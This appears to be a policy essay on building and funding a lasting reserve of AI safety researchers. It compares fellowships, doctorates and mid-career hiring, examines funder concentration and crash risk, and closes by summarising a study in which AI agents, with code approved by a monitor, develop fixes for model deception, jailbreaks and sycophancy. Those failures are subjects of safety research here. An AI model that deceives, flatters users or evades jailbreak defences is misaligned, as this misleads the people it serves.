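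Keeping ten such people employed would cost about $2 million a year, at the earlier guess of $200,000 each. That is a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend in five months. Under the break-even rule, a 1 per cent yearly chance of needing them would justify this if having them ready were worth more than $200 million, although other projects might do more good with the same money. A funder who finds that too speculative could pay six departing researchers for six months to write down what they tried and why it didn't work. This would cost about $600,000 and has to happen before they start other work.

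## What do doctoral programmes, fellowships and mid-career hiring each supply?

When a field loses researchers, as agent foundations did in 2024, it needs to replace them. Doctoral programmes take years but can turn a beginner into an independent researcher. Fellowships take months and mostly redirect skills that people already have. Professionals hired from other careers may know how to run a team or a large software system but have to learn about AI safety.

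Many people in the field have trained in a university research group. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and about two-thirds held a PhD or were working towards one. The share in the whole field may be lower, because the survey recruited mainly through a research conference and 71 per cent of respondents worked in universities.

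### What a place costs and what it buys

SPAR, the largest fellowship, is part-time and remote and lasts three months. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round. MATS is full-time, lasts 10 to 12 weeks and takes place mostly in Berkeley and London. AI companies also run fellowships, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, each for four months.

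Kidd, answering donors' questions for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure is probably out of date, because the $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing that MATS offers for winter 2027 already total $43,200 before housing, meals and staff. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, and an unofficial copy of an earlier page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, gives a stipend of $3,850 a week. At those rates, four months of stipend and computing would cost roughly $125,000 per fellow.

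At the $80,000 a year assumed earlier for students in AI safety, a five-and-a-half-year doctorate costs $440,000, about as much as ten places at MATS.

| Route | Length | Cost per person | Output | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctorate | 5.3–5.7 years (median) | About $440,000 (assumed) | No good count for AI safety | No good figures for AI safety |
| Kairos's SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Unclear | Over 500 in the latest round | About 80 people in full-time posts, from all Kairos programmes |
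| MATS | 10–12 weeks | Over $43,200 | About 240 a year planned, plus an autumn cohort | 75% in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $125,000 | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Mid-career hire | No standard length | Mainly salary | No good count | No good figures |

The cheaper places provide much less supervision. SPAR asks its mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, and in autumn 2025 it had 309 mentees on 80 projects, according to Kairos. A mentor who gives six hours a week to four people can spend about 20 hours on each over three months. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets about 250 hours over the whole doctorate.

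Fellowships can teach less because they choose people who need less teaching. When MATS scored applicants to its summer 2026 experimental research track, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent (MATS, 2026). It reduced the research score by 15 per cent if the experience came from an adjacent field and by 40 per cent if it came from a distant one. A mathematician with a perfect research record could therefore score the same on research as a machine-learning student with a middling one. Mathematicians could apply to a separate theory track, but this formula would make it hard for them to change subject.

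A fellowship pays for only the last step in someone's training. A university has usually paid for the earlier steps, and if universities trained fewer researchers, fellowships would have fewer good applicants.

### How many fellows stay in AI safety

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd earlier put the share at 80 per cent for alumni from before 2025. The drop may mean little, since the newer figure includes people who finished recently and may still be studying or looking for work.

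Some evidence comes from outside the programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay used the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships to estimate that about 80 per cent were still in AI safety. He calls the figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without formally defining what counts as working in AI safety. A third of the profiles came from MATS. People who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the figure too high.

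Clay also found that 11 per cent of alumni went on to another fellowship. The share was 7 per cent for MATS but 20 per cent for ERA, a fellowship he had expected to lead directly to jobs. He considers this inefficient. One reader replied that some people may need six months rather than three to change careers.

Kairos used a stricter test, counting only participants who now had full-time posts at organisations focused on AI safety. An AI agent searched for everyone who had taken part in Kairos's programmes, and staff then checked the jobs of the people it found. They confirmed about 80 people who met the test. This is a much smaller share than 80 per cent, since its SPAR programme had 309 mentees in one round alone, though many of Kairos's participants are students who may not be looking for jobs yet.

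None of these figures shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 100 fellows cost $40,800 each and 75 of them stay. If all 75 stayed because of the fellowship, each addition to the field cost $54,400. If 50 of them would have entered without it, the other 25 cost $163,200 each. That is still well below the cost of a doctorate, but some doctoral students would also have entered the field without help.

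### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Employers still say they can't find the people they need.

In late 2025 MATS asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders why. They worked in AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government. John Teichman did all the interviews, and the resulting report gives his overall impressions without statistics. Its coverage of governance is thinner because fewer interviews dealt with it. MATS chose whom to approach and, as a training programme, has a stake in what employers want from such programmes.

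The main shortage was of experienced people who could supervise others, and this also affects whom each organisation hires. For example, a group with four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors has room for eight juniors. After that, its next hire has to be someone who can work alone, even if 300 beginners apply.

Hiring mistakes do a lot of damage to such a group, so it relies on recommendations from people it trusts. The interviewees valued having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a respected colleague who had, more than interviews, credentials or publications. They had little use for ordinary academic references, because professors call all their students brilliant. A fellowship is therefore valuable even to someone who learns little from it. Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, but 30 mentioned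 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

Some employers wanted placements longer than three months, which they thought was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Teichman also recommends that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence and the ability to choose promising problems. This would take little effort and could help good candidates who lack professional connections.

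There were exceptions. Some larger organisations had people free to supervise new staff but could not get permission to hire.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) tries to separate what is known about the field's talent shortages from what people merely repeat. It draws on the posts and documents its author could find from about the past three years, interviews with five senior operations professionals, and conversations with others in the field. It treats the shortage of experienced researchers as well supported, and finds that research managers and senior operations staff are also scarce. A few dozen grantmakers handle hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they sometimes leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them.

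She is less sure that the field has too few leaders or founders, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal. There is almost no recent public information about what governance organisations need. She also couldn't find a reliable count of people working full time on AI safety in 2026. Without one, nobody can say whether the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year are too many.

The author had been in the field for only four months, and she notes that much of her material comes from a few organisations, including MATS, so her agreement with the MATS interviews is not independent confirmation. She also reports, from her own unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The two largest, MATS and SPAR, accept about 5 per cent and over 8 per cent respectively. She also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

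### Chlipala's bet on university groups

Adam Chlipala, the professor who urged funders to consider university research groups, said in the same comment on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* that he would bet individual US research groups now produce more people very well trained in securing software than all AI safety fellowships combined. He gave no figures and acknowledged that more investment in fellowships could change this. He also has an interest in where funding goes, since he invited funders to contact him.

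The claim could easily be true, though it sounds extreme. A group of eight doctoral students produces about one and a half graduates a year, so Chlipala would win the bet if all the fellowships together trained fewer than two verification experts a year. Few fellowships concentrate on verification, and three months is very little time to learn to write proofs like those for seL4. But the result would not apply to interpretability, which fellowships teach much more often.

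To test this, someone would need to choose research groups in advance, so that the results don't reflect only the best ones, and list everyone who left those groups or finished a fellowship in the past five years. A sample of these people could then do the same task, such as writing a specification for a small program and proving that the program meets it, with AI tools allowed. Experts would mark the results without knowing who had trained each person. The test would also have to account for what people could do when they arrived, because a fellowship shouldn't be credited with the verification expertise of someone who already had a doctorate in formal methods. It should also record what each route cost and who still works on securing software.

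Nobody seems to have collected this data. Even a list of graduates from a dozen research groups and their current jobs would be more informative than the bet.

### What fellowships do better

A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2026 will probably finish around 2032. Kairos thinks the most promising people in its programmes now begin doing useful work within five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. This is its own judgement of a select group, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Some participants have dropped out of university to start sooner, which may leave the field with fewer people who have deep training.

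Fellowships can also change direction quickly. MATS (2026) added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations for its autumn programme, whereas a university entering a new subject may first have to hire a professor. SPAR says it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so it can try many ideas at once. A participant whose project turns out to be a dead end has lost three months, while a doctoral student may spend years on a problem before finding that out.

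Fellowships may best serve a reserve of research expertise by retraining people who already have the hard part of the skill, such as verification experts who need to learn how AI agents fail. Universities would still have to train those experts.

### Recruiting people in mid-career

Some jobs need experience that neither a doctorate nor a fellowship provides. Adding a safety method to a commercial AI model, for example, means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The MATS interviewees said this takes senior software engineers, and that AI companies mostly find them among their own staff. Governance work often needs someone who has worked in government and knows how its institutions make decisions.

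Fellowships are a poor way to attract established professionals. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that they would have to give up a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme that may not lead to another post. The essay proposes inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, giving grants to those who want to change careers, and matching them with advisers or co-founders. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used contest results to pick successful debaters and introduced them to AI safety.

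According to the essay, a week of reading and a weekend workshop would teach professionals enough about AI safety to get started. One commenter doubts this, except perhaps for operations staff. The commenter thinks some obstacles usefully filter out people who aren't committed, but admits they also exclude people with families to support. The essay gives no figures on how many of the debaters changed careers.

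Research management looks like a more promising use of experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week on each fellow, three of them on planning, feedback on drafts and keeping the project on schedule. If a manager takes over those three hours, the mentor can support five fellows in the ten hours a week that two would otherwise take. Kairos plans to hire research managers to help SPAR's newer mentors. Research managers can't replace an expert's judgement about whether a result is correct, but they would give the expert more time to assess it.

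### When companies hire the teachers

AI companies can pay trainees more than other programmes do. Anthropic's stipend is $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, while MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. The gap is probably wider for experienced researchers.

People who join a company often get access to models that nobody outside can study. They may still work on safety, but some move to other work. Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of the fellows in his sample, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on training new models at Anthropic.

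It is hard to tell how many safety researchers the companies employ. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked them and, when they declined to answer, commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees, according to the column in Mint.

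OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but gave no alternative figures. Anthropic said that all its key teams do some safety work, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond. Glass.ai's search of public profiles will miss people who don't describe their work online, but it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for rewards, so some of the 373 may not be permanent safety staff.

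Anthropic's fellowship figures partly support its objection. If more than 35 per cent of roughly 200 fellows joined the company to work on safety, that is about 70 people, well over half of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted. Some may have joined after March, but either the fellowship supplied a remarkably large share of Anthropic's safety staff or Glass.ai missed many of them.

When a professor leaves, the university loses both a researcher and a supervisor of future doctoral students. A professor who supervises four doctoral students at a time and would have worked for another 20 years would have trained about 15. A department short of money may not hire a replacement. The mathematics institute in California poses the same risk if its visiting professors don't return to their universities.

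A professor who joins a company can still teach. MATS relies on mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a company researcher who takes two fellows a year would work with 40 people in 20 years. But each fellow would get only a few months of attention, and the company could ask the researcher to stop whenever it needed the time for something else, whereas teaching is part of a professor's job at a university.

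### Who will train the next group?

A reserve can renew itself only if its members train people who later train others. In the growth model used earlier, one expert in twelve leaves each year, so experts stay for twelve years on average. A professor with four students at a time produces almost nine graduates in twelve years, and the field stays the same size if one of the nine becomes a supervisor. A mentor who takes two fellows a year works with 24 in that time, so only one in 24 has to become a mentor.

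Fellowships may well produce people who can supervise other researchers. Kidd says that 10 per cent of MATS alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations or teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, and founders usually have to supervise people. Some of them might have done so without MATS. SPAR will consider mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone could finish MATS and soon be mentoring in SPAR.

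That may be too fast. If employers can't tell after three months whether someone can work alone, that person probably isn't ready to teach others to do so. MATS lets fellows apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and says it has recently accepted about 80 per cent of those who applied. Kidd also described plans for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. Both would cost more per person than a short fellowship, but they are probably a better way to build a reserve than spending the same money on more beginners.

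Funders could ask each programme how many of its alumni from five years ago now supervise someone. MATS began in late 2021, so it will soon be able to give that number for its first fellows.

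## Can today's funding sustain a field for a decade?

Training people who can later train others takes funding that lasts longer than a fellowship. AI safety has more money than ever before, and a small part of it could sustain several small fields for ten years. But funders mostly commit it for one to three years at a time, and much of it depends on the value of AI companies.

### How much money there is

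Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Published 2025 grants from two of Coefficient's funds add up to a higher figure, about $400 million. One fund covers AI and the other covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the $400 million may include work that the $351 million leaves out. It also excludes any grants Coefficient hasn't published. The $1 billion is Coefficient's own projection. Coefficient's totals count money when it is promised, so a three-year grant made in 2026 adds its full amount to the 2026 total.

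Estimates for other funders are rougher. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and would reach about $350 million in 2026 if the second half of the year matched the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, might give $250 million, a guess based on $130 million of grants by the summer. Including smaller funders, the total for 2026 is roughly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. This total counts some money twice, because funders also give to one another's programmes.

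Keeping a reserve would take little of this. At the earlier guess of $200,000 each, 200 experts cost $40 million a year. A fund that earns 3 per cent a year above inflation could pay them for ten years if it started with

$40 million × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰)/0.03 ≈ $341 million

which is slightly less than Coefficient committed in August 2026.

### Anthropic's listing

Much more money may become available. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

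Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the agency that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

The donors may also prefer other causes, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money. The founders could keep their pledge by giving all of it to fight malaria. If they gave 2 per cent of the $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, that would be $224 million a year, enough for more than five reserves of 200 experts.

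The pledge's value also rises and falls with the share price. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value has since nearly tripled without anyone promising a larger share. Within a week of the listing, the shares were trading below their listing price, according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*.

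### What a grant promises

Coefficient's newest programme is meant to create organisations quickly. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and calls top talent the bottleneck to progress. The programme offers three sizes of funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
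| Pre-seed, to test an idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed, to launch an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale, for exceptional founders or proven organisations | $20 million to over $200 million | No stated length |

Founders can pay competitive salaries, and can apply for more money within months if their work is going well. These terms suit someone building a tool for detecting dangerous AI behaviour much better than a professor who wants to train two doctoral students a year in agent foundations, because even the longest stated funding period would end before her first student graduated.

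Coefficient's other grants have similar lengths. Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance typically offered one or two years of funding. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, supports projects lasting several years but pays for them one year at a time. Later payments depend on progress and performance, according to the foundation's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026).

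Short grants can add up to long support. Coefficient had already funded Epoch for four years, and the latest renewal would bring the total to seven years. An established organisation with a good record can reasonably expect renewals, and the funder can stop if the work becomes useless, as the break-even rule requires. But grants in unpopular fields are the least likely to be renewed.

### If AI companies lose their value

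*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

Having several funders protects an organisation less if the funders' wealth rises and falls together. Anthropic's founders and employees hold Anthropic shares, the OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI shares, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. A group with a grant from each of them could lose all three grants in the same year.

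Coefficient itself looks less directly exposed. Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation. That was about 2 per cent of the total, though the stake has probably grown a lot since. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now spends heavily on AI, so a crash could hurt the rest of his wealth too. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

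How likely is a crash? Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked about the chance that the leading AI companies lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who co-founded the funding platform Manifund, wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October and published them in November with comments from about five people. One commenter said that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent, and would have guessed higher if anything. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent for every two years, the chance of at least one crash in a decade would be

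1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

so anyone planning to keep a field going for ten years should expect a substantial risk of one. The 10 per cent is only a guess, of course.

Another commenter suggested that a crash may not matter much, because money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. This is a good point about projects designed for the next two years, but a poor argument against funding a reserve, since slower progress gives people time to finish their training and use it.

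The cause of the crash also matters. Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case AI could remain just as dangerous after the donors had lost their money. A serious accident, or a treaty halting AI development, could create demand for inspectors and verification experts just as AI shares collapsed.

A crash might take some time to reach grantees. One founder told Newcomer that venture capital firms change their behaviour only after a downturn has lasted about nine months, because they have already raised the money they are investing. A foundation that holds cash could likewise keep making grants for a while, but an employee who plans to donate shares next spring would have less to give as soon as the share price fell.

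### What FTX's grantees lost

One funder of AI safety has already collapsed. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and by the end of June it reported about $132 million in grants and investments for AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Its staff resigned together on 10 November, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

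Some grantees lost promised money that they had planned to live on, and people had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. Others had received their money but might have to return it, because bankruptcy courts can recover gifts that an insolvent or fraudulent company made. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, returned a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, later agreed to pay FTX's creditors about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

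Other funders helped limit the damage. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for support, and the non-profit Nonlinear offered small emergency grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in the same areas while it worked out how much it could afford. The field's largest remaining donors had become poorer in 2022, the year FTX failed, because Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds.

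AI safety as a whole kept growing after FTX collapsed, which suggests that a field can survive the loss of a big funder if another one remains. It is less clear how the field's smaller parts fared, because there seems to be no full count of the projects that closed or the people who left. Unlike the FTX collapse, a fall in Anthropic's share price would not put money already paid to grantees at risk, since creditors can't usually reclaim past gifts just because the donor's shares have lost value.

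### What happens when growth stops

A field can suffer when its budget merely stops growing. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.7 billion to about $27 billion. The budget then stayed nearly flat, and inflation reduced what it could buy. Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories expecting more growth. The share of research grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006.

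Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the rapid rise in US National Institutes of Health funding from 1998 to 2003, and the sudden slowdown that followed, created serious problems in the job market for researchers. The extra money also didn't fix long-standing problems with scientific careers, such as how long young people wait for an independent post. They argue that funders should favor younger researchers when awarding grants, because research also trains the people doing it and younger people have longer to use that training.

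A simple calculation shows why a flat budget feels like a cut. Suppose every grant lasts four years and pays the same amount each year. When the budget stops growing, the only money for new grants comes from grants that are ending, so the funder can start only as many as it did four years earlier. If the budget had been doubling every five years, the number of new grants falls in a single year by

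1 − 2^(−3/5) ≈ 34 per cent

even though total spending hasn't changed. People who already have grants notice nothing, while newcomers find a third of the places gone.

AI safety has grown much faster than the NIH did. Suppose all Coefficient's commitments are two-year grants paid in equal halves. With commitments of $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, it would pay out about $675 million in 2026. If it kept its payments at that level in 2027, $500 million would go to the second half of the 2026 grants. The remaining $175 million or so would cover the first half of only $351 million in new grants. New commitments would fall by almost two-thirds even though total payments stayed level.

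Coefficient Giving is growing quickly anyway because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also thinks organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. If transformative AI does arrive that soon, worrying about the job market of 2032 would be a mistake. The NIH's experience is mainly a warning for a funder that also wants its fields to last.

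### When money raises pay

When research funding increases, some of the extra money raises scientists' pay instead of producing more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists can't rise quickly. Using American wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related subjects. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. For example, if a funder spends 10 per cent more and pay rises by 3 per cent, it gets less than 7 per cent more research.

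Employers who receive no government money still have to match the higher pay, so they can afford fewer researchers. The same could happen to universities that train people for AI safety. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, including $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the organisation pays well above academic and non-profit norms, so a university group on a fixed grant may lose people to it.

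Goolsbee's finding applies less strongly where researchers can come from elsewhere. Higher pay at non-profits might attract engineers who would otherwise have worked on AI capabilities, or keep people from leaving for AI companies. But it can't quickly add to the few people who know why past definitions of an agent failed. In a small field where training takes a long time, raising pay without adding training posts mostly moves the same experts between employers.

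Funders also have trouble finding people to support. Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to see. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, turned away about 740 applications. The difference probably arises because many academics have a project to propose, but few people are ready to found an organisation.

Someone also has to assess these proposals. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. A busy grantmaker may reasonably think her time is better spent on something larger than a grant for ten researchers in agent foundations.

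### Public money in the United States

Mathematics and control theory depend more on public budgets than on fortunes made in AI, which protects them from a fall in AI shares but exposes them to political budget cuts. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) budget by 57 per cent, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. In January 2026 Congress enacted $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3 per cent.

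An enacted budget doesn't guarantee that a particular grant will survive. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, and courts ordered it to restore some of them. A doctoral student whose supervisor's grant is cancelled can lose funding even if the agency's total budget is stable.

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) argues that the government should fund a wide range of research over many years, because companies won't pay for ideas that are hard to turn into products. Its best example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. NSF grants supported Andrew Barto's research on the subject long before AI companies needed it. The paper also reports that the share of new AI doctorates going to industry rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022, which threatens the supply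 of teachers. The paper comes from an association of computing researchers, who would benefit from the spending.

### China's missing donors

Independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. The country has 539 billionaires, but a 2016 law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

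Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting about the same share from within China.

The Chinese state therefore pays for most safety work, at institutions with other priorities. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops AI models. Its budget probably depends less on share prices than a Californian non-profit's does. But ChinaTalk argues that young Western researchers can spend years at small non-profits on ideas that no government or company considers important, while Chinese researchers have few places to do this. A reserve of expertise consists largely of people working on such ideas. If a treaty required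 Chinese inspectors and alignment researchers, China might have to find them in state laboratories and universities.

### Choosing how to pay

The risks a researcher bears depend on how the funder pays. The costs below are for one researcher at $200,000 a year, with money set aside earning 3 per cent above inflation.

| Method | Protects against | Gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project grant | Money stuck in failed work | Any promise to students | $400,000 |
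| Six-month bridge grant | A gap between funders | Long-term security | $100,000 |
| Ten-year grant, paid into a separate fund | Changes in fashion and a donor's losses | The chance to move the money | $1.7 million |
| Endowed post | The same risks, with no end date | Control over what the holder studies | $6.7 million |
| Standing institute | The loss of any single grant | Independence from the institute's leaders | $200,000 a year, plus shared costs |

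A ten-year grant protects a researcher only if the donor has already handed over the money and it is in safe investments. If the $341 million for 200 experts stayed in AI shares and those shares fell by 80 per cent, about $68 million would remain, enough for less than two years. Paying up front also leaves less money for other researchers at first. In 2025 the US administration required the NIH to pay for more of its multi-year grants in full at the start, so the agency made fewer new awards.

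Endowed posts are best for people who teach. A professor with a permanent post can take on a doctoral student without worrying about next year's budget, though the student still needs funding. But the professor may lose interest in the field, and the funder can do little about it. A funder could reduce this risk by endowing a post in a department where several people work on related subjects, so that the university has a reason to appoint a successor in the same field.

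Standing institutes keep teachers, tools and students together, which none of the other methods does, but their reliability depends on the people who run them. CSIRO was a permanent national agency when it disbanded the seL4 group, and MIRI had supported agent foundations for more than a decade before it changed its priorities. England's support for vulnerable subjects, which paid universities directly, lasted about seven years.

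Bridge grants are cheap and can preserve a lot of expertise. Six months of funding from the University of New South Wales helped keep the seL4 researchers together until they found other support. The NIH has a similar award for good applications that narrowly miss a full grant. But bridge grants only work if another funder takes over, and in a general financial crash there may not be one for years. The money for them also has to be in cash or bonds before the crash.

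For a field of 20 experts, a funder might combine these methods. It could endow four posts for the best teachers, give eight researchers ten-year grants and eight others two-year grants, and keep six months' pay in reserve for the 16 without permanent posts. This would cost about $45 million, or less than 5 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The short grants would let the funder try new people and ideas, and the four teaching posts would stay funded even if it later lost interest or most of its money.

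## Does human expertise keep its value as AI takes over research tasks?

A student who applies for a doctorate now will start in autumn 2027 and, at the median pace, finish in early 2033. If AI systems can do the same research by then, her funder will have spent about $440,000 on a skill that employers no longer need. This is the best argument against a reserve, and it applies no matter how stable the funding is.

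Forecasts differ on whether she would finish in time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in her first year. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, five years after she would graduate. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

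OpenAI's date is its own target for one kind of work, while the institute asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could replace specialists in one subject long before it reached that standard. The institute has also said that its experts seem to be underestimating progress.

A funder needs to know the yearly chance that the skill will become useless. If it is 5 per cent, the chance that the skill is still useful after five and a half years is

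0.95^5.5 ≈ 75 per cent

If it is 30 per cent, that falls to about 14 per cent. Existing experts don't have this wait, so under the break-even rule fast AI progress is a stronger argument against starting long training than against keeping the experts we already have.

But research involves many skills, and AI is taking over some of them much faster than others.

### Research that a benchmark can score

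*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents, developed at Anthropic, that look for ways to make other models behave better. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

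The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

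For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 in this study.

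The difference in cost still matters. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Excluding the hardware for training, five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, which is less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work.

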